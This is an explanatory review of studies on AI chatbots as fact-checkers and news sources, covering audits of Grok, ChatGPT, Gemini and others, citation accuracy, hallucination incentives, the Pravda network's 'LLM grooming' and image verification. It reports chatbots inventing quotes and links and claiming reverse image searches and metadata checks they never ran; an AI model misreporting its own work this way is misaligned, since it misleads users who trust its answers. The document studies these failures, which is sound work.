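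Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that it had retested the claims on the Gemini website, where the chatbot "consistently debunked" them. Two of the three Gemini models did belong to an older generation, but the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also wrong in seven of the 33 cases. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so correct answers in the retest don't show what Gemini would have answered on the day each claim spread.

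### PolitiFact's six grades of truth

In the largest test, reported in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues gave 15 models political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. They based their main results on 6,137 claims. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which range from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they didn't have enough information.

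DeVerna and colleagues report the results as macro F1, a score between 0 and 1. It starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the claims the model gave that label that really carry it. Recall is the share of the claims carrying the label that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model labels 100 claims "Half True", and PolitiFact gave that rating to 40 of them and to 200 claims in total. The model's precision is 0.4 (40 of 100), its recall is 0.2 (40 of 200), and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.27. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all six labels. A model that always chooses the most common label does poorly on this measure because it scores zero on the other five.

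Without web search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. If the six labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.17, so these models were of little use for this task. Versions designed to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average.

Web search greatly improved some models' scores, though DeVerna and colleagues call the gains "moderate". The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly tripled, from 0.27 to roughly 0.77, and its smaller version gained 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search and hardly ever cited a page. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers.

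Much of GPT-4o's improvement probably came from looking up the answer. In 46% of its responses, it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. A chatbot should do this when someone is checking an old rumour, but it makes the score a poor guide to how well GPT-4o would judge claims that nobody has checked yet. DeVerna and colleagues note that they didn't test breaking news.

The six labels also make the models look less accurate than a simpler question would. A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" gets no more credit than one that answers "True", though "False" would have served most users well. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much older model, correctly judged nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the researchers reduced the scale to true and false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "True" claims to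 47% for "Mostly True" ones.

All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and companies have since replaced them. The finding most likely to last is that good evidence raises scores. Scores rose again when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which suggests that the models had mainly lacked information rather than the ability to use it.

### Why the results differ

The five tests measured different things, as the table shows.

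| Test | Claims | Wording | What counted against the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Posts that X users had asked about, true and false | Users' own requests | A different rating from a human fact-checker's |
| NewsGuard | Ten false news claims per round | Neutral, leading and malicious | Repeating the claim; in some reports also not answering |
| NPR | 15 false stories linked to three governments | Neutral and leading | A muddled or completely wrong answer |
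| Full Fact | Claims its reporters were about to debunk or clarify | Neutral | A major error anywhere in the answer |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 6,137 political claims rated by PolitiFact | The bare claim and who made it | Any label other than PolitiFact's |

The choice of claims probably matters most. NewsGuard, NPR and Full Fact all picked claims that had already fooled people, and nobody knows how common such claims are among the questions people ask. In NewsGuard's June 2025 results, chatbots failed 40% of the time if non-responses count as failures. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a failure rate of only 24% a month earlier, on claims from a Russian propaganda network. The chatbots can't have become that much worse in a month. The failure rate also varied by language in a NewsGuard audit that the Social Science Research Council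 lists, from 34% in French to 55% in Russian, with English at 43%.

Leading and malicious prompts make a test harder. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends them as "a feature, not a bug", because some people do use chatbots to confirm what they already believe or to produce propaganda. This justifies testing such prompts, but not averaging the results with those for neutral questions. When a chatbot writes a false news story on request, the user isn't checking a fact and the chatbot hasn't misjudged one. About a third of NewsGuard's headline figure reflects responses to such requests. Leading questions are closer to real fact-checking, since people often ask why something happened before finding out whether it did.

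Testers also differ in how they count refusals. In NewsGuard's August 2024 test, the chatbots' failure rate was 18% if refusals count as harmless, 49% if they count as failures, and 26% if they are excluded. In August 2025 the chatbots refused no questions, so the rate was 35% by all three methods. The failure rate therefore nearly doubled by the first method, fell clearly by the second and rose moderately by the third. NewsGuard counts refusals as failures because it holds that AI developers should provide accurate answers about the news instead of avoiding the subject. But "I don't know" may be the best available answer about a rumour that nobody has yet investigated.

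Results also depend on whether a chatbot is tested through its API or in the version the public uses. Renault and colleagues got better results from Grok through the API than from the public bot, while OpenAI and Google complained that API testing had made their products look worse. An API call may use an older model, lack web search or leave out instructions that the consumer app adds, but it may also use a stronger model than people get for free. API tests are easier to repeat than tests done by hand in the app, but they are further from what users see.

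Finally, a chatbot's verdicts can only be scored against an agreed right answer, and many claims don't have one. The fact-checkers hired by Renault and colleagues disagreed with each other in about four cases out of ten. NewsGuard and NPR largely avoided this problem by choosing provably false claims. That makes their scoring more reliable but leaves out the doubtful cases, where users may need the most help.

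### What a "false" verdict is worth

NewsGuard and NPR used only false claims, so their audits don't measure how often chatbots reject true ones. Full Fact's list includes a few such mistakes. For example, Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales. How much these mistakes matter depends on what share of the claims people check are true.

Call the share of true claims t, and suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on true and false claims alike. It then wrongly rejects 20% of the true claims and correctly rejects 80% of the false ones. The chance that a "false" verdict is wrong is

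0.2t / (0.2t + 0.8(1 − t))

If half of 1,000 claims are true (t = 0.5), the chatbot wrongly rejects 100 of the 500 true claims and correctly rejects 400 of the 500 false ones, so 20% of its 500 "false" verdicts are wrong. If 90% are true (t = 0.9), it wrongly rejects 180 of the 900 true claims and correctly rejects 80 of the 100 false ones, so about 69% of its 260 "false" verdicts are wrong. The chatbot is just as accurate in both cases, but in the second there are more true claims for it to wrongly reject. Once more than 80% of the claims are true, a "false" verdict is more likely to be wrong than right.

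"True" verdicts, by contrast, become more reliable as t rises. Fewer than 3% are wrong at t = 0.9, but about 69% are wrong at t = 0.1, which is close to the mix of claims that professional fact-checkers choose. "False" verdicts are almost always correct at t = 0.1. A chatbot could therefore look excellent at rejecting the rumours that fact-checkers write about and still mislead people who ask it about ordinary news.

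On X, the base rate of true posts seems to be near one half. If 90% of the posts had been true, a bot with 80% accuracy would have answered "true" 74% of the time, but Grok's clear verdicts were split about evenly. The public expects roughly this split. In a September 2026 poll of 1,000 American adults that Wack and Warren commissioned, the median guess was that Grok answers "true" to such questions 45% to 54% of the time. The 20% figure is therefore a reasonable illustration for X, but the base rate may be 0.9 or higher for someone who pastes articles from a good newspaper into a private chat.

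Real chatbots may not be equally accurate on true and false claims, and the share of their "false" verdicts that are wrong depends heavily on how they treat the true ones. Suppose a chatbot rejects 75% of false claims, roughly the rate at which NPR's chatbots debunked propaganda, and confirms 95% of true ones. If half the claims it checks are true, only about 6% of its "false" verdicts are wrong. If 90% are true, about 38% of those verdicts are wrong, though this would fall to about 11% if the chatbot confirmed 99% of true claims. To estimate these numbers for an actual chatbot, testers would need to give it many true claims that people have doubted, along with false ones.

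## Do chatbots report the news and cite sources faithfully?

A chatbot can reach the right verdict on a claim and still misreport the news or link to a page that doesn't support its answer. In the spring of 2025, the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or about 11%. Both numbers came from the page it cited, but according to that page, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 disasters they recorded, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

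Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the chatbot answers they rated for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.

### What the broadcasters found

Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part in the study, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions had come from audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" The broadcasters also added local questions, which brought the total asked to more than 3,000, but the main results come from 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

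The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it added a point of view to a broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". The 45% includes every answer with a significant issue on at least one criterion. Including milder issues raises the figure to 81%.

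The threshold for "significant" was partly an editorial judgement. Added opinions counted if they could damage a broadcaster's reputation for impartiality. Sourcing problems included links to pages that didn't contain the claim and untraceable claims credited to a broadcaster. The sourcing figure also includes every answer without a link to a specific page, even if everything in it was true.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
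|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini raises the average problem rates considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. But Gemini was no worse than the others on accuracy. Overall, 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems, with each of the four assistants between 18% and 22%.

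Gemini often failed to show where its information came from. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

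The wording of the prompts may have encouraged this. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini followed the instruction only by naming the broadcaster. Few ordinary users ask for news this way, so the sourcing figure may be higher than it would be in everyday use. This objection applies less to the accuracy figure.

Many of the factual errors were outdated information. Several assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

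Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently invented two quotes and reworded a third.

One mistake especially relevant to fact-checking is treating a lack of coverage as a denial. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not.

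The EBU published a toolkit for AI developers along with the study. It contains a checklist for a good answer to a news question and a detailed classification of errors to monitor and fix. Classifying the errors is useful because they need different fixes. Using a newer page would correct the name of the pope, for example, but wouldn't stop a chatbot from inventing a quote or from treating a satirical column as news, as Perplexity did in an answer about Tesla.

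### Can publishers judge answers about their own work?

The broadcasters were not neutral judges. The study calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content, and for regulators to consider intervening. CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Journalists also hold answers to newsroom standards that many readers wouldn't apply. For example, the Dutch broadcaster NOS objected when ChatGPT called some climate measures "positive steps", because "positive" is a value judgement.

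According to DW, the German broadcaster, the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer. This makes the comparison between assistants fairer, but the journalists could still have been too strict with all four. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. Possible reasons, according to the EBU, include differences in language, available sources and how journalists understood the scale.

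On the other hand, a broadcaster's own staff are well placed to notice when a chatbot credits them with something they never published. Many of the errors, such as quotes that don't appear in the cited article, also don't depend on editorial taste. A more serious limitation is that the journalists rated only AI answers, so nobody knows how many significant issues they would have found in human-written news summaries if they had rated those blind as well.

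The BBC had earlier run a similar test on its own, using answers from December 2024. Going by the BBC's ratings alone, 51% of 362 answers had a significant issue in the first test, compared with 37% of 237 in the second. That drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The results improved even though the first test used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free versions, which are usually weaker.

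The EBU and the BBC do not appear to have repeated the study in 2026, so its results describe products from spring 2025, such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, which the companies have since replaced.

### Invented links and poor citations

Researchers had found problems with citations before the EBU did. Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford University put 1,450 queries to four early AI search engines. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reported that about half of the statements in the answers had no supporting citation, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the statement they were attached to.

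In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of how eight AI search tools handled content from 20 news publishers. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the tools invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee correct citations. Paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than their free versions.

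If a chatbot links to a copy of an article, the copy may still support the claim, but the original publisher loses the visit. An invented link gives no evidence for the claim, and readers who open it may blame the publisher. The EBU study found invented links in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that such links would make readers think it had quietly deleted articles on polarising subjects.

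More recent studies have checked whether the linked pages support each claim in an answer. A claim is supported if the cited page backs it up, whether or not the claim is true.

A false statement can have a source that supports it. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026), a reporter for the American newsroom ProPublica describes how he came to think he had missed something major in a story. He had run into a feedback loop between Google's AI answers and a real company's fictional website. The phone numbers listed online for a supposed multinational oil storage company matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Checking whether the site said what Google claimed would not have exposed the problem.

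True statements without support are more common, at least in Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, a company that makes software for checking AI text against its sources, tested the overviews on 1,609 factual questions with known answers. With Google's Gemini 3 model, about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. Full support was a strict standard because the cited pages had to back every claim in an overview, including details the question hadn't asked for.

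When Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, its overviews became more accurate but harder to verify through their links. The share of overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, the Miami Herald reported. Among the correct ones, the share that their linked sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. By these figures, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

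Google told reporters that the study had "serious holes" because its questions came from an OpenAI test that contained errors and did not reflect what people search for. Errors in the test's answer key could change the 91% figure, but not the results of comparing overviews with their linked pages. The objection about unrealistic questions is stronger, though a larger study that used real searches partly addresses it.

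### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending US queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used an AI model to split the overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

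Of these claims, 11.0%, or about one in nine, lacked proper support:

- 7.0% did not appear in any cited page that the researchers could read. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on the site AXS, which none of its sources mentioned.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
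- 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

Huo's report for NPR describes a small fraction of the unsupported claims as fabricated and the rest as lacking citations. That is a little misleading, because every overview in the study had at least one link. In most cases, the linked pages didn't mention the claim. The researchers didn't check whether the claims were true, so the 11.0% is not an error rate, and the Coachella claim may well have been correct.

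The real share of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11.0%. The researchers didn't read cited posts on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, some of which may have contained the missing information. If every unsupported claim in an overview that cited such a post was supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts and school closures were also wrongly marked as unsupported, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. The AI model used for checking seems to have been a smaller source of error. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts and found the other two too lenient towards Google.

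Support was strongest for claims about health (95%) and politics (94%), which are among the subjects where mistakes matter most. But about half of the trending searches were about sports, and only 74 overviews were about health, so the health figure is weak evidence about answers to everyday medical questions.

Unsupported claims add up over a whole answer. Nine in ten claims were supported, but the overviews contained about 13 claims on average, and only 42% of overviews had support for every claim. This is close to Oumi's result, even though the questions were very different.

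Google told NPR that AI Overviews sometimes draw on several pages, and that the related searches it runs can take them beyond the user's question. The use of several pages doesn't explain much, since the researchers compared each claim with all the cited pages they could read. The related searches may explain a good deal. If Google used a page without citing it, the claim could be well founded, but the reader couldn't tell.

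Citing more credible sites would not necessarily solve this. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between a site's credibility and whether it supported the claims attributed to it.

### Links that few people open

Some citations make a chatbot's answer look well researched but don't support it. Staff at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations". Perplexity, for example, listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three of them. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

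Anyone who opened those links would have noticed the problem, but most people probably don't open them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a Press Gazette commentary (Reeves, 2026), reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. AI summaries also seem to reduce visits to other sites. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Some of those lost clicks wouldn't have helped anyone check facts, since people who only want a football score don't need to open a page. But readers who see a link to a trusted site and don't open it haven't checked whether the site supports the answer.

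*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions, describes a case in which a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake and cited sources for it. Both human reviewers and a citation-checking program concluded that none of the cited pages gave that instruction. A parent who didn't open the pages would have had good reason to think the advice came from them.

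A court in Munich found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. Google had argued in court that users can check the overviews themselves and that it warns them about possible errors. The company is challenging the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

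## Why do chatbots get facts wrong?

Grok's mistake about the Glasgow fire probably had several causes. The fire was newer than the model's training data, the video came with a false caption, and chatbots often can't trace where a video comes from. Grok could still have replied, "I don't know." The way companies train and test models helps explain why chatbots so rarely do that.

### Why models guess

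In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to write text that resembles its training data. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. The model learns that a date should follow "was born on", but if the data contains little about the person, it can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. They estimate that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contains no mistakes.

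Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. A model that writes statements can also sort them, because it assigns each one a high or low probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write badly. Roughly,

share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly

This rule holds when half the statements in the sorting test are true and there are many more plausible wrong answers than right ones. A model with no information about a birthday can only guess which statements about it are true, so it gets about half of them wrong, and nearly every date it writes is false. The rule hardly applies to a simple true-or-false verdict, which has only one wrong answer. It matters more for the names, places and dates that chatbots add to their verdicts.

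Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance. But developers measure progress with tests, and most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of correctly guessing the year of a photo averages 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. For a true-or-false verdict, a coin toss averages half a point. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

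They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a mistake costs three points. The 30% guess now has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model does better by declining. An answer with an 80% chance of being right still earns 0.2.

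This explains why a model might bluff, but it doesn't show how many false verdicts come from bluffing. The same incentive presumably existed before web search became common, when chatbots still declined many of the prompts in NewsGuard's audits. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive, because models are still rewarded for guessing whenever a search finds nothing useful.

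A NewsGuard test from January 2026 suggests that chatbots seldom admit their limits. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed videos made with OpenAI's video generator Sora to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and asked whether the videos were real or AI-generated. OpenAI acknowledged to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot tell. ChatGPT disclosed this limitation in 2.5% of the tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. More often, the chatbots gave a confident answer. ChatGPT, for example, said that a fake video about digital IDs on British phones "does not appear to be AI-generated".

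### News that nobody has checked yet

For ordinary news, web search mostly makes up for the age of a chatbot's training data. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026, each based on a BBC article from the same day, in one of six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. Switching off web search lowered accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 percentage points. In a one-day comparison, the models scored 16 to 17 points lower on average without answer options to choose from, so people who type their own questions will probably get more wrong answers than the main results suggest.

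Most of the remaining errors also came from search. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. It had misread the right page in only 3.3%.

Chatbots made the most errors in Hindi, where their accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but the chatbots relied on English-language maritime sources that put it at 10% to 12%. The study counts this as an error, though it isn't obvious that the BBC's figure was better. Its queries also came from servers in the US, which may have made Hindi pages harder to find.

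A published article answered each of these questions, but people often ask Grok about a rumour before such an article exists. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* is a study by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation. DFRLab collected about 450,000 posts by Grok in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June 2025, the first days of the conflict. An AI model flagged nearly 130,000 of them as related to the conflict, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

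One AI-generated video, viewed more than 6.8 million times, appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Some replies described the airport as damaged and others as undamaged, occasionally within the same minute. Grok also placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and misread the video's only text, "Tel Aviv" in Arabic, as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport".

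Before a Community Note appeared under a post containing a viral video, 31% of Grok's replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv airport. Grok began citing the note about a minute after it was first recorded and used it in 67 replies to reject the video, although some other replies still treated the footage as real. Grok could use a correction once volunteers had written one, but before then it had little information to check the video against. These figures come from a single video, so the 31% is not a general error rate for breaking news.

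Accurate reporting can also make a fake look more plausible. Grok relied on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN when it judged another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, to be authentic. But a report that missiles hit a city doesn't show that a particular video of the damage is real.

Grok sometimes said it couldn't verify a claim instead of guessing. DFRLab examined more than 170 replies about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, and found that Grok consistently gave this answer.

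Grok could draw on professional fact-checks from the first days of the 2026 war on Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reviews replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. Factnameh published 92 checks and investigations before the ceasefire on 8 April. Mentions rose from three on 27 February, the day before the war began, to 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages.

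Many of these replies concerned the school in Minab. Posts claimed that footage of the strike came from Afghanistan or Pakistan, but Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited Factnameh's findings. These replies were better than the ones that placed images of the strike in Jakarta. But the review includes only replies that named Factnameh, which are probably among Grok's better ones, and it gives no error rate.

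Sometimes a correction exists but the chatbot can't read it. In a survey that ASL19 cites, 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that collect pages for AI companies, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

Some subjects never get reliable coverage. A search in such a data void returns mostly unreliable pages, which propagandists can supply. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to target chatbots more than human readers.

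The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". It could work if the pages ended up in the training data of future models, or if a chatbot retrieved them while answering a question.

A month later, NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". In NewsGuard's audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of their answers, debunked them in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2% (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*).

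In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

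Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, Pravda links would appear in answers to many kinds of question. Instead, the links came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as questions about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked produced hardly any. The researchers concluded that a shortage of reliable pages explains the links better than manipulation does.

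Their study is small, since its 416 answers come from only 13 questions. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots and included prompts meant to get around safeguards, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard did count debunks separately, but outsiders can't check how it handled borderline answers without the scoring rules.

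The smaller study offers some evidence against Pravda as the main cause. Its percentages imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Pages that Gemini didn't cite may have influenced its answers, but the links the chatbots did cite explain few of the failures.

However, even if planted pages work only on obscure subjects, someone can notice that nobody else has written about a subject and deliberately fill the gap. Riddle, which publishes analysis of Russia, argues that this makes the two sets of findings compatible. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated story about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, The Decoder reported. The story came from the Pravda network, and Moldovan politics gets little coverage in English, so the case fits both explanations.

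A working paper by Morgan Wack, which Huo describes, also combines the two explanations. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers found that a model's answers can improve greatly once fact-checks enter its training data. Huo gives no figures for either effect.

### Why chatbots don't filter out bad sources

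A careful reader would trust one good page over ten dubious ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news site gave a particular figure, usually a wrong one, and asked again. They repeated this nearly 670,000 times with 13 models and 132 news sites.

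In matched comparisons, models weighed their sources poorly. They changed their answers more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one 51% to 52% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%. The size of the change had almost no correlation with a site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07).

When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site's reliability, the ratings agreed moderately well with those of human experts (a correlation of 0.41). But the models still didn't consistently give more weight to the sites they had rated highly. The experiment used invented figures and no real search, but the results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that the figure came from a web search.

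Search engines can make up for this weakness by returning mostly good pages. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots with web search cited mostly credible sources. The weakness therefore matters most in a data void, where the search engine has few good pages to return.

Good journalism can also be hard for a chatbot to reach. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its site, and in Suzgun and colleagues' test, GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of answers. State-backed outlets have more reason to make their work easy to collect. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American foreign policy think tank FDD, attributes these outlets' prominence in chatbot citations to their large output, global reach and accessibility.

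The evidence suggests that scarcity is the more general cause and that planted pages are one way of exploiting it. None of these studies shows that the Pravda network changed a model through its training data, though that route is possible. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in Nature of how governments' control of the media can influence models' answers.

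Blocking the Pravda network's own websites would not be enough either. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda pages in March 2025 and began using the network's posts on the Russian social media site VK. However, Alyukov and colleagues still found it linking to Pravda in April. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and Community Notes, both of which chatbots use as sources.

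### Why pictures are hard

Most of the major errors that Full Fact recorded were about pictures and videos. Fact-checkers usually start with a reverse image search, which turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for a match. Chatbots generally describe the picture in words and search for that description, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* explains, but the same description can fit many pictures. One version of ChatGPT identified a photo of a wrecked kitchen, taken in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake, as a scene from the war in Ukraine. Shelling there had left a similar kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

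In an August 2025 test, researchers gave seven chatbots ten photos by professional photojournalists and asked for the place, date and photographer of each. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. The best model, GPT-5, did so just over a quarter of the time.

Models can also give a clue too much weight. Grok placed a photo of the 2024 floods in Valencia in Venice, Italy, based on European details and a shirt with the words "Venice Beach". Perplexity identified the right flood from the licence plates, buildings and muddy water, then searched for photographers who had covered it. Its answer was completely correct, but it failed on the other nine photos.

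When a chatbot can't find a picture, it can nearly always find an event that looks similar, and it is likely to name that event if its training rewarded guessing. ChatGPT invented a history for the Glasgow video, claiming that an Israeli outlet had first posted it in October 2024. Rejecting a false caption is easier because the chatbot only has to choose between yes and no. NPR (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said an image didn't come from the Israel-Iran war, but then attributed it to the wrong military operations.

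Chatbots also report checks they never made. When asked about a photo of the Myanmar earthquake, Copilot claimed to have used three reverse image search tools and read the file's camera data, although the file contained no such data. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture in Moscow. GPT-5 said a real Reuters photo from Gaza was AI-generated, partly because a "thorough reverse search" had supposedly failed to find it in the news. All seven chatbots tested labelled at least one genuine photo as AI-generated.

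Chatbots also fail to recognize AI-generated videos. For NewsGuard's Sora test, Chomnalez and Marchl removed the visible watermark from 20 Sora videos and asked each chatbot two questions about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermark in place, the rates were 30%, 7.5% and zero, so the chatbots seem to have relied heavily on it. Grok mistook the watermark for the logo of a broadcaster called "Sora News". The failures include answers in which the chatbot declined to judge. The test had no genuine videos, so it doesn't show how often the chatbots would wrongly call a genuine video AI-generated.

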